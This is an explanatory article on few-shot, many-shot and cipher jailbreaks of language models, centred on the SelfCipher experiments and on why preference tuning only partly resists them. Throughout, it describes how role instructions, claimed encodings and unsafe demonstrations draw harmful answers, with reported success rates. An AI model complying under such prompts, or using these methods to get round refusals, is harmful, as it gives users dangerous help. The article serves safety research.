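# Few-shot and cipher jailbreaks, and why preference-tuned models partly resist them

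## How models learn to refuse, and two ways of getting round it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually refuse plainly worded requests for harmful help, such as help with a crime, but some unusual prompts get past these refusals. A few-shot attack puts up to about 20 invented examples before the request, each showing an assistant complying with a different harmful request. A cipher attack encodes the request and has the model answer in the same encoding. SelfCipher, which is related to both, uses plain language but tells the model that it is communicating in a cipher and adds a few unsafe examples. Training on human preferences makes these attacks less effective but doesn't stop them, for reasons that depend on how models learn to refuse.

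### From predicting text to preferring answers

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. This teaches the model grammar, facts and programming, along with any abuse and dangerous instructions in the collection. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their solution at OpenAI, which produced the InstructGPT models, became the usual approach.

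It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model imitates example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write such answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

Imitation shows the model good answers but never a bad one marked as bad. Preference tuning adds that information through judgements about which of two answers is better. Say a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A reads "About six minutes, then cool it under the tap." Answer B reads "Eggs are a popular breakfast in many countries." A labeller picks A. SFT would use only A, as an example to copy, whereas preference tuning uses both answers and pushes the model towards A and away from B.

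The same procedure can teach a model to refuse, because a refusal is the preferred answer when the request is harmful. The model has to learn which combinations of task and subject are unsafe, rather than just spot bad words. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) observe in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that a request to design a bicycle is harmless and so is a request for the history of bombs, whereas a request to design a bomb is unsafe.

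Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does preference tuning in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to score answers to prompts, so that answers like A score higher than answers like B. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The penalty is used partly because the reward model is only accurate on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

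Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the language model on the judged pairs themselves. They first measure how far training has shifted the probability of each answer, written $s(y)$ below, and then make the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ as small as possible:

$$
s(y)=\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]
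$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the egg question), $y_w$ is the preferred answer (A) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (B). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The shift $s(y)$ is therefore positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. $\beta$ controls how close the new model must stay to the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of judged pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set.

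At the start the two models are identical, so $s$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss on the egg pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63. Each training step pushes A's probability up and B's down, with a harder push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

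RLHF and DPO aim for similar results because they share the goal of getting high reward while staying close to the reference model. The ideal solution is the reference model with its answers reweighted by their reward. Rafailov and colleagues use this to work out the reward from the probabilities that the ideal model and the reference model give each answer. The equivalence rests on a standard assumption about how preferences depend on reward, and it applies to the ideal solution, so two actual training runs can still produce different models.

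The formula averages only over $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds only ordinary English questions, the formula doesn't constrain how the model responds to a question in Morse code, and the response depends on how far the training generalizes.

### Examples and encodings in the prompt

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but the model can still learn a task from its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. One of its test tasks was removing stray symbols from a word. A model shown that "b.r!ead" becomes "bread" and "ap/p,le" becomes "apple" will tend to answer "table" when given "t?a-ble". Each solved example is called a demonstration, or shot. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically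 10 to 100. Performance on the symbol task improved with the number of demonstrations, and improved faster in larger models.

They deliberately left open whether the model learns something new on the spot or recognizes a task from pretraining. The question was still open in 2025, when the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* listed Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression among the ways researchers have tried to explain the ability.

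A few-shot attack uses the same ability to change how the model treats requests, by giving it demonstrations of an assistant complying. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, stress that the demonstrations needn't concern the same subject as the final request, because they are meant to set a general level of safety rather than teach a particular skill.

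An encoding replaces characters according to a fixed rule. A Caesar shift of three moves every letter three places down the alphabet, so "bread" becomes "euhdg". ASCII, a standard computers use to store English letters as numbers, turns the same word into 98 114 101 97 100. Anyone who knows the rule can read either version, and large models have learned many such rules in pretraining.

The best-known cipher attacks add other material to the encoded request. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) assigned the model a role as an expert in the cipher, explained how the cipher works, and included a few unsafe demonstrations written in it. Because their cipher attacks are also few-shot attacks, it is hard to attribute a success to the encoding alone. SelfCipher, from the same paper, keeps the role and the demonstrations but uses no actual cipher.

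Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. Yuan and colleagues call this measure the unsafety rate.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Why would any of this work on a model that refuses the plain request? The usual answer comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed that safety training fails in two ways. (This is Alexander Wei; the few-shot paper is by Zeming Wei.)

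They call one of them competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the goal of following instructions against the goal of being safe. In their main example, the prompt asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. This is a harmless instruction, and training penalizes models for refusing those. A refusal right after the agreement would be unusual in pretraining text, so the model tends to carry on with the answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing under this attack, compared with 6% when the opening was changed to "Hello!" and 3% with no attack. The wording of the opening therefore seems to matter, although 22% of 32 is only seven answers, and Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers with either opening.

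Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt trace the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective includes the penalty for drifting from the earlier model and a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety has to be traded against other goals even during safety training. They think a bigger model would have the same problem.

Mismatched generalization, the other failure mode, occurs when a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover. This can happen because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With request and answer both in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, did so for only 3% because it couldn't decode the prompts. About 91% of its answers were unclear, and it also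 failed on a harmless control question.

Mismatched generalization is the claim that models learn to refuse in a narrower range of situations than they learn to follow instructions. Instruction-following can extend well beyond the training examples. Ouyang and colleagues found that their InstructGPT models sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, even though such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data.

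Ciphers are the standard example of this failure mode. Few-shot attacks are harder to classify. They seem to involve competing objectives, because demonstrations of compliance encourage the model to continue the pattern while safety training encourages it to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested an early few-shot attack with its examples laid out as JSON, a common data format, and classed it with prompts that dictate the opening and style of an answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests, and Claude v1.3 gave none. But they also list unusual formats such as JSON among the things safety training may have missed, so either failure mode could explain the attack's success. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues instead study attacks by demonstration as a case of in-context learning. They use the label "competing objectives" for a separate kind of prompt,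 which they then combine with the demonstrations.

SelfCipher fits neither category neatly. The request, the demonstrations and the answer are all in ordinary English or Chinese, so there is no unfamiliar encoding that safety training could have missed. An instruction to speak in cipher doesn't obviously compete with safety either, since a model could refuse in cipher as easily as comply. But the attack drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 about as often as real ciphers did. Yuan and colleagues lean towards mismatched generalization as the explanation, because safety tuning happens mainly in natural language, and merely telling a model to leave natural language may take it outside what that tuning covers. They may be right, but the prompt also contains unsafe demonstrations, which could account for much of the effect. Separating these explanations takes experiments that remove one ingredient at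 a time.

The two failure modes therefore seem best treated as a useful way of sorting attacks, with some experimental support, rather than as an established mechanism. The paper that proposed them acknowledges that commercial models could be tested only from the outside. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the account as a prominent hypothesis and the specific causes as insufficiently understood.

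### From the first reports to the present

Users were sharing jailbreaks on social media as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Early in 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak reported that talking to GPT-4 in Morse code worked as a jailbreak. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) included both kinds of attack in an early taxonomy, listing encodings under "orthographic" techniques and misleading examples under "few-shot hacking". Their few-shot example differed from the later attacks in that it used sentences with the wrong sentiment labels, meant to confuse the model about its task. *Jailbroken* appeared in July 2023. By October, Wei, Wang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 81% on GPT-4 using demonstrations of harmful compliance.

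Prompt length at first limited how many demonstrations an attacker could include. Over the course of 2023, context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil and colleagues used the longer windows for many-shot attacks, with up to hundreds of demonstrations. On the tasks they tried with Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) treats the weakness as general to models with enough size and context, and reproduces it in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) interprets the attack as something like temporary fine-tuning that happens while the model processes the prompt.

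GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a Caesar shift of 13, but in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt predicted that more capable models would understand more encodings and so be vulnerable to more cipher attacks. The first part of that prediction has held up. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decodes several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 cannot. Of the 28 jailbreaks the team gathered, mostly from experienced testers, 19 use ciphers, but the collection was hand-picked, so it doesn't measure how common ciphers are among attacks in general. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer frontier models can learn a cipher from the prompt and that their alignment weakens when they communicate in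 it.

Training has also improved, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much that helps. The researchers measured how often a model refuses harmful requests and subtracted how often it refuses harmless requests on similar topics. The difference shows whether refusal tracks harm or just the look of the prompt. They followed one published recipe for small open models from SFT through DPO to a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The difference rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded text. The gains were nearly equal, so encoded text stayed about as far behind as before. These figures cover the whole recipe and can't isolate DPO's contribution. The rest of the evidence has to show what preference tuning changes in a model and what it leaves in place.

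## What the SelfCipher experiments found

Yuan and colleagues, who presented SelfCipher at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, removed or replaced parts of their prompts one at a time to see which mattered. Their experiments are small and the models are old, but the results rule out some of the simpler explanations.

### A cipher prompt with no cipher in it

SelfCipher grew out of CipherChat, the framework that Yuan and colleagues built for attacks with true ciphers. A CipherChat prompt puts a block of instructions before the explanation of the cipher and the unsafe demonstrations. The instructions give the model its expert role, state that the conversation will be in the cipher, and forbid the model to translate, because in early trials models that received only encoded text tended to translate it instead of answering it. The demonstrations also give the model some practice with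 the encoding. A simple program decodes whatever the model writes back.

SelfCipher's instructions mention a "Cipher Code" without saying how it works, and an extra sentence stresses that the model must understand the code and answer in it. But no cipher is used, so the request and the reply are both in ordinary language.

The requests came from a Chinese safety benchmark, which Yuan and colleagues translated into English with Google's translation service and corrected by hand. They used 199 requests from each of 11 domains, including crimes, privacy, insults and mental health. Every request in a domain came with the same three demonstrations, with answers written by people. The main targets were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Both ran at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable next token.

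GPT-4 also judged the answers. To check its judgments, two people rated samples of answers in the Crimes domain, and GPT-4 agreed with them 96.3% of the time on average. For its own SelfCipher answers in English, agreement was 97.9%. The errors went in both directions. In one case, GPT-4 flagged an answer that confirmed a crime was technically possible but warned the user against it. Errors at this rate can't explain a gap of 70 percentage points between two prompts, but they could explain a gap of one or two.

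The researchers checked the judge only in the Crimes domain, where "unsafe" comes closest to its usual meaning in jailbreak research. Some of the other domains contain innocent questions, such as whether long phone use is bad for the eyes, and an unsafe answer to one of these is merely nasty or discouraging. The models gave unsafe answers almost 100% of the time in the domains on insults, unfairness and mental health. Those rates probably reflect how readily a model copies the tone of its examples more than how it comes to drop a refusal.

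### Taking the prompt apart

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the 199 Crimes requests for each version of the prompt that Yuan and colleagues tried.

| Prompt | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, Chinese | GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe demonstrations only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Full SelfCipher | 70.9 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 35.7 |
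| SelfCipher without demonstrations | 3.0 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| SelfCipher with harmless demonstrations | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| SelfCipher with "Cipher Code" replaced by "English" or "Chinese" | 1.0 | 9.6 | not reported | not reported |

In English, GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers to the plain requests, two when the unsafe demonstrations came first, and six with the SelfCipher instructions but no demonstrations. The full prompt, which combines the instructions and the demonstrations, produced unsafe answers to most of the requests, 141 in all, compared with the roughly eight expected if the two effects simply added up.

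Each part alone may still move the model a good deal of the way towards a harmful answer without changing the measured rate, because at temperature 0 only the most probable answer appears. Suppose, to simplify, that a model either refuses or complies, and that the demonstrations raise the probability of complying from 1% to 40%. The model would still refuse every time, and the measured rate would stay at zero. Perhaps only the combination raises the probability above 50%. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by drawing many answers per request at a higher temperature, but they report only one answer to each.

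When harmless question-and-answer pairs replaced the unsafe demonstrations, GPT-4's rate fell to 1.0%. The instructions are confusing and may not make clear that an answer "in Cipher Code" should look like plain English, but harmless pairs clarify this as well as unsafe ones do. The demonstrations therefore evidently need to be unsafe to have their effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, the rate was 2.5% with harmless demonstrations and 12.6% with none, perhaps because the harmless ones led the model to behave as an assistant normally does.

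In the smallest and most informative change, Yuan and colleagues replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" but kept the rest of the prompt, including the expert role, the insistence on the right language and the unsafe demonstrations. GPT-4's rate in English dropped from 70.9% to 1.0%, the same as with the demonstrations alone. So neither the prompt's length nor the mere assignment of expertise can explain SelfCipher's success. The prompt has to describe the conversation as being in something other than ordinary language.

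The Chinese result is less clear. The swap left a rate of 9.6%, or about 19 unsafe answers, whereas the demonstrations alone produced one. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that emphatic role instructions can help elicit unsafe answers even in a familiar language.

The design limits these results in two ways. All 199 requests used the same three demonstrations, and another set might have given quite different rates. When the researchers removed the "role", they removed the whole block of instructions, including the announcement about the cipher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of giving the model a part to play from the effect of claiming that the conversation is in code.

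### SelfCipher on other models

Yuan and colleagues also tried SelfCipher on six other models, again with English requests about crimes. Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, gave unsafe answers to 70% of the requests. For Meta's Llama-2-Chat, the rate was 16% with 7 billion parameters, 24% with 13 billion and 0% with 70 billion. It was 6% for Claude 2 and 2% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a late member of the GPT-3 family.

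These results could be read as a comparison of training methods. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the data-labelling company Scale, describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor, which OpenAI trained with SFT. Meta and Anthropic also used RLHF for Llama-2-Chat and Claude 2. Falcon seems to be the exception. The model card for TII's *Falcon-180B-Chat* lists three fine-tuning datasets, Ultrachat, Platypus and Airoboros, and mentions no preference tuning. On this reading, SelfCipher succeeded at most 24% of the time against the five models with preference tuning and 70% of the time against the one that apparently had none.

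But GPT-4 doesn't fit the pattern. Yuan and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on RLHF and other safety measures before releasing it, yet its rate under SelfCipher was 70.9%, about the same as Falcon's. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another RLHF model, also had a higher rate than any of the five. Preference tuning therefore didn't guarantee resistance to this attack in 2023.

Falcon's 70% is also hard to interpret because Yuan and colleagues don't report how the six additional models answered plain requests. GPT-4's rate rose from zero, so the attack must have caused nearly all of it. Falcon's starting rate could have been zero or 50%. TII recommends that users develop their own guardrails, and the model may have had little safety training. In that case, its result would reflect a lack of refusal training in general rather than of preference tuning in particular. The models also differ in size,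 pretraining data and developer, any of which could matter.

The samples were probably small. Every percentage for these models is an even number, which would fit samples of 50, the size Yuan and colleagues used for a similar check on GPT-4. Claude 2's 6% would then be three answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. The two smaller Llama models would have eight and twelve answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Falcon's result would be more reliable, at 35 out of 50 with an interval of roughly 55% to 82%, well clear of the other five models.

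Yuan and colleagues ran Llama-2-Chat 70B through a public demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and suspect that a safety prompt built into the demo lowered the model's rate. They don't say which demo they used. *Update app.py*, a small code change proposed by the user wholewhale, shows that one Hugging Face demo of this model instructed it by default to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. If they used that demo, the 70B version had safety instructions that the smaller versions may have lacked.

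However, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between the Llama sizes in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. They ran SelfCipher as a comparison on a different set of requests and got 25.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 1.3% for the 70-billion one. This close agreement makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance in one demo, though both experiments could have used a safety prompt.

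There is less evidence from later models. *QueryAttack* (2025) reports CipherChat as a baseline, with success rates of 19% on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 16% on GPT-4o and between 0% and 5% on several Llama 3 and Gemini models. The drop from 70.9% isn't a reliable measure of how much newer models improved, because the requests and the judging differed from those of Yuan and colleagues. CipherChat also includes true ciphers as well as SelfCipher, and a low rate with a true cipher may only mean that the model couldn't read the request.

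*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers took the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no safety training yet, and taught it to refuse by SFT alone. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Training on as few as 800 harmful requests made the model refuse most plainly worded ones. SelfCipher and three other unfamiliar attacks still worked well against it, even with 5,000 harmful requests in the training data. This shows that the weakness wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's 2023 models, and that learning to imitate refusals doesn't cure it. The test doesn't show how much preference tuning would have helped, because the researchers didn't train a matching model that way for comparison.

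### Is there a secret cipher?

Yuan and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that large language models have a "secret cipher". They suggest that models learn the idea of a cipher from pretraining text and then develop ciphers of their own. A prompt that mentions a cipher supposedly triggers this ability, so that the model encodes the request and decodes its answer internally, in a form that safety training never reached. They were inspired by earlier claims that smaller language models have a "secret language" in which absurd strings carry meaning.

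One piece of evidence is the word swap, which shows that mentioning a cipher is essential. Another is that GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt and a string of scrambled letters, digits or symbols, replies with a string in the same style, but declines to help without the prompt. The researchers also tried to teach GPT-4 invented ciphers, such as a random rearrangement of the alphabet, and failed even with more than ten demonstrations. They concluded from this that a model relies on ciphers in its pretraining data.

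These results can be explained without supposing that the model has a private code. A model can answer meaningless gibberish with plausible gibberish of its own, and Yuan and colleagues don't report any attempt to decode the strings. Rivasseau found that newer frontier models can learn arbitrary ciphers from the prompt, so the failure with invented ciphers may have been a limit of GPT-4 in particular. The word swap shows that mentioning a cipher matters, but not why.

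There is also some evidence that SelfCipher does not switch on an internal cipher, since one would expect such a cipher to behave like a real one. With harmless demonstrations, which gave it no unsafe answers to copy, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to 25.6% of requests in a Caesar shift and 39.7% in Morse code, but only 1.0% under SelfCipher. ASCII was a partial exception among the real encodings, with a rate of 2.0%.

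Yuan and colleagues' informal trials also suggest that the jailbreak doesn't depend on ciphers. The model gave a harmful answer when they replaced "Cipher Code" with a nonsense word or "fake language", but refused when they used "human language". They published only one answer per version, all to the same request, so the evidence is anecdotal. Still, a nonsense word has no connection with any cipher the model could have learned about, so the result fits the researchers' simpler suggestion that telling the model to leave natural language is enough for the jailbreak to work.

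### A part to play or an unfamiliar setting

If there's no secret cipher, two other explanations remain. SelfCipher may give the model a role to play, so that staying in character competes with refusing, which is roughly a case of competing objectives. Or it may create a setting so unlike the safety training data that the model is less inclined to refuse, which is roughly mismatched generalization.

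One of GPT-4's mistakes supports the role-play explanation. Yuan and colleagues tried SelfCipher on 100 harmless tasks, and GPT-4 completed 99 of them. One task was to classify the sentence "That test was a breeze" as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4 answered that in Cipher Code the sentence could mean "The mission was completed easily." There was no code, so the model had invented a hidden meaning, as someone playing a spy might. The 9.6% that remained after the word swap in Chinese also fits this explanation, because the model can still try to follow an instruction to be an expert on Chinese and speak only Chinese.

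The "English" version of the prompt also assigned a role and failed completely, which is evidence against the role-play explanation but doesn't settle the question. A chatbot already speaks English expertly, so that role requires nothing new and may give it no character to stay in. The word swap removed the strange setting and the interesting role at the same time.

Studies of what happens inside models give more support to the unfamiliar-setting explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of their refusal-trained Llama model as it read different prompts. Plainly harmful requests formed a group well apart from helpful ones, but the unfamiliar attacks, including SelfCipher, lay away from that group and overlapped with the helpful requests. Jain and colleagues found a related pattern in the models they fine-tuned, where the weight changes from safety tuning acted on jailbreak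 prompts much as they acted on safe ones. This held for both SFT and DPO. In both studies, the training seems to have taught the model to recognize harmful requests in their usual form.

Such measurements can't rule out role-play, though. Wang and colleagues' unfamiliar attacks also included jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, many of which rely on role-play. These prompts overlapped with helpful requests in the same way. A model playing a role might well process a harmful request like an ordinary one. The overlap shows that the model fails to treat the request as harmful, but this failure could have several causes.

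GPT-4 retains some tendency to refuse under SelfCipher. It gave very few unsafe answers when the prompt contained the SelfCipher instructions without the unsafe demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also drew up to 128 answers to each request at temperature 1 and scored only the safest, which reduced SelfCipher's success rate to below 10%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge to respond safely but doesn't consistently use it. But this test is generous to the model. A model with only a 2% chance of responding safely on each draw would do so at least once in 128 draws about 92% of the time, so the result is compatible with a very weak tendency to refuse.

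An unfamiliar setting seems the better explanation for why the words "Cipher Code" matter so much, with the unsafe demonstrations then giving the model a pattern to continue. Role-play probably contributes something, but the secret cipher seems unnecessary.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would vary the role and the setting separately, with the same unsafe demonstrations throughout. One prompt could give the model a vivid role in ordinary English, such as a lighthouse keeper who never breaks character. Another could assign no role and state that the text is in an unknown notation. The lighthouse keeper prompt should get more harmful answers than the other if role-play is what matters, and fewer if the unfamiliar setting is. Researchers would also need several sets of demonstrations, and many answers per request at a higher temperature, to detect partial effects.

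Testing commercial models would give an ambiguous result. Their developers have seen many role-play jailbreaks and may have trained specifically against them, so the lighthouse keeper prompt could fail for that reason alone. An open model with known safety data would avoid this problem. Researchers could train two copies of it on the same refusals, but set some of them in a conversation supposedly held in code for one copy, and in a conversation with the lighthouse keeper for the other. They would then try both attacks on both copies. If each copy mainly resisted the attack that used the setting from its training, the coverage of the training data would be the main cause. If both attacks still worked about equally well on both copies, a conflict between instructions and safety would be more plausible, since extra examples of refusal don't remove that conflict.

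Whether the model has a secret cipher is easier to check. A researcher could use the SelfCipher instructions to ask the model to encode a harmless sentence, such as "The bread is on the table", then start a new conversation with the same instructions and give the model only the encoded string. If the model has a secret cipher, it should recover the sentence more often than chance. The researcher would have to exclude strings in Morse or any other public code, because a capable model could read those without a secret cipher.

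## When an encoding defeats refusal and when it defeats the model

SelfCipher requires no decoding because the whole prompt is in plain language. With a true cipher, the model may fail to decode the request, or may decode it but fail to write a coherent answer in the cipher. Either failure stops the attack, just as a refusal would. The success rate of a cipher attack therefore depends on the model's ability to use the cipher as well as on its tendency to refuse.

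### Decoding, complying and answering

Suppose developers train a model to refuse questions about baking bread, and a user asks for a recipe with every letter shifted three places. For the attack to succeed, the model must decode the request well enough to understand it. It must then comply instead of refusing, and the recipe it writes, also in the cipher, must work. If $D$, $C$ and $A$ stand for decoding, complying and answering competently, the probability of success is

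$$
P(\text{success})=P(D)\times P(C\mid D)\times P(A\mid D,C)
$$

The bar means "given that", so $P(C\mid D)$ is the probability that the model complies if it has understood the request. The formula is the standard rule for the probability that several things all happen. It holds even if the model doesn't take the steps in order or never writes the request out in plain English.

The product can go up and then down as ciphers get harder, as these invented figures for the bread model show:

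| Cipher | Decodes | Complies, if it decodes | Answers competently, if it complies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Hard | 15% | 90% | 40% | 5% |

The model decodes the easy cipher almost perfectly and recognizes the kind of request it has learned to refuse. It decodes the medium cipher slightly less well, but it usually complies because the text looks so unlike its safety training data. It would comply with nearly any request in the hard cipher, but it rarely decodes the request correctly. The same three rows could describe one cipher given to a strong, a middling and a weak model.

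A harder cipher raises the attack's success rate only if compliance goes up by a larger factor than the product of decoding and competence goes down. In the table, compliance rises twelvefold between the easy and medium ciphers, while the product of the other two falls by about a third. If the model refused equally reliably in every cipher, harder ciphers would only lower the success rate. The fall at the hard end is safer to predict than the initial rise, because compliance can't go above 100% but decoding can drop to zero.

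### How much of GPT-4's weakness was comprehension?

Yuan and colleagues published data that allow a rough version of this calculation. Besides the unsafety rate, they measured a validity rate, the share of answers that are natural and relevant to the question, whether or not they are safe. Human annotators judged the validity of 50 answers per cipher. A refusal can count as valid, so plain requests scored 100% for validity and 0% for unsafe answers. Validity reflects both decoding and the ability to write a coherent reply. Dividing the unsafety rate by the validity rate estimates how often a model gave an unsafe answer when it could follow the conversation.

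| Encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid | GPT-4: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (English) | 48% | 37.2% | 78% | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 52% | 39.2% | 75% | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 72% | 26.6% | 37% | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |
| SelfCipher (English) | 100% | 38.2% | 38% | 96% | 70.9% | 74% |
| SelfCipher (Chinese) | 100% | 35.7% | 36% | 100% | 53.3% | 53% |

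This division is calculated from two samples of different sizes, 50 answers for validity and 199 for safety, and does not appear in Yuan and colleagues' paper. It assumes that the judge never marked a garbled answer as unsafe.

In ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers almost twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4's better comprehension of the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a valid answer only about half the time, and an estimated 78% of its valid answers were unsafe, compared with 68% for GPT-4. These estimates are too rough to show which model was more willing to comply. GPT-3.5 Turbo's validity rate in ASCII was measured on only 50 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%, which would put the unsafe share of its valid answers between roughly 60% and 100%.

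GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearer in the two Chinese encodings, which write characters as numeric codes. In both, a much smaller share of GPT-4's valid answers was unsafe, and the difference is larger than sampling error is likely to explain. In Unicode, even its raw unsafety rate was lower.

With SelfCipher, by contrast, comprehension can't explain why GPT-4's unsafety rate in English was almost twice GPT-3.5 Turbo's, because both models understood nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues say GPT-4's rates are higher because it is better at understanding and following instructions. This seems plausible here, since SelfCipher depends on the model following an odd instruction. Greater ability may therefore make a model more compliant as well as better at decoding, though the Chinese results show that this doesn't always happen.

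Claude 2 gave valid answers to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of its answers were unsafe. Falcon-180B-Chat gave no valid answers in ASCII. Counting only harmful answers would give zero for both models, even though Claude 2 could read the requests and Falcon couldn't. Falcon's 70% unsafety rate under SelfCipher suggests that it would have been easy to attack in ASCII if it had understood the encoding.

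The unsafe demonstrations affect decoding as well as compliance. Without any demonstrations, GPT-4 could hardly produce a valid answer in Morse code or a Caesar shift. Some of their apparent effect on compliance therefore came from helping the model use the encoding, which fits the earlier finding that harmless demonstrations still led to many unsafe answers in both. The instructions mattered less in these two encodings. When Yuan and colleagues removed them and kept the demonstrations, GPT-4's unsafety rate fell from 73.4% to 52.8% in the Caesar shift and rose slightly in Morse code, from 55.3% to 60.8%. Under SelfCipher, the same change almost eliminated unsafe answers. A real cipher apparently moves the model away from ordinary language even without instructions.

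### From familiar shifts to invented alphabets

In 2023, a model's ability to read a cipher depended heavily on how often that cipher appeared on the web. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on harmless sentences encoded with shifts of the alphabet from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% for any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% for a shift of 13 and none for the rest. Yuan and colleagues happened to use a shift of 3, and GPT-4 gave valid answers to 94% of those requests. It might well have failed with a shift of 4, as it did with the ciphers they invented.

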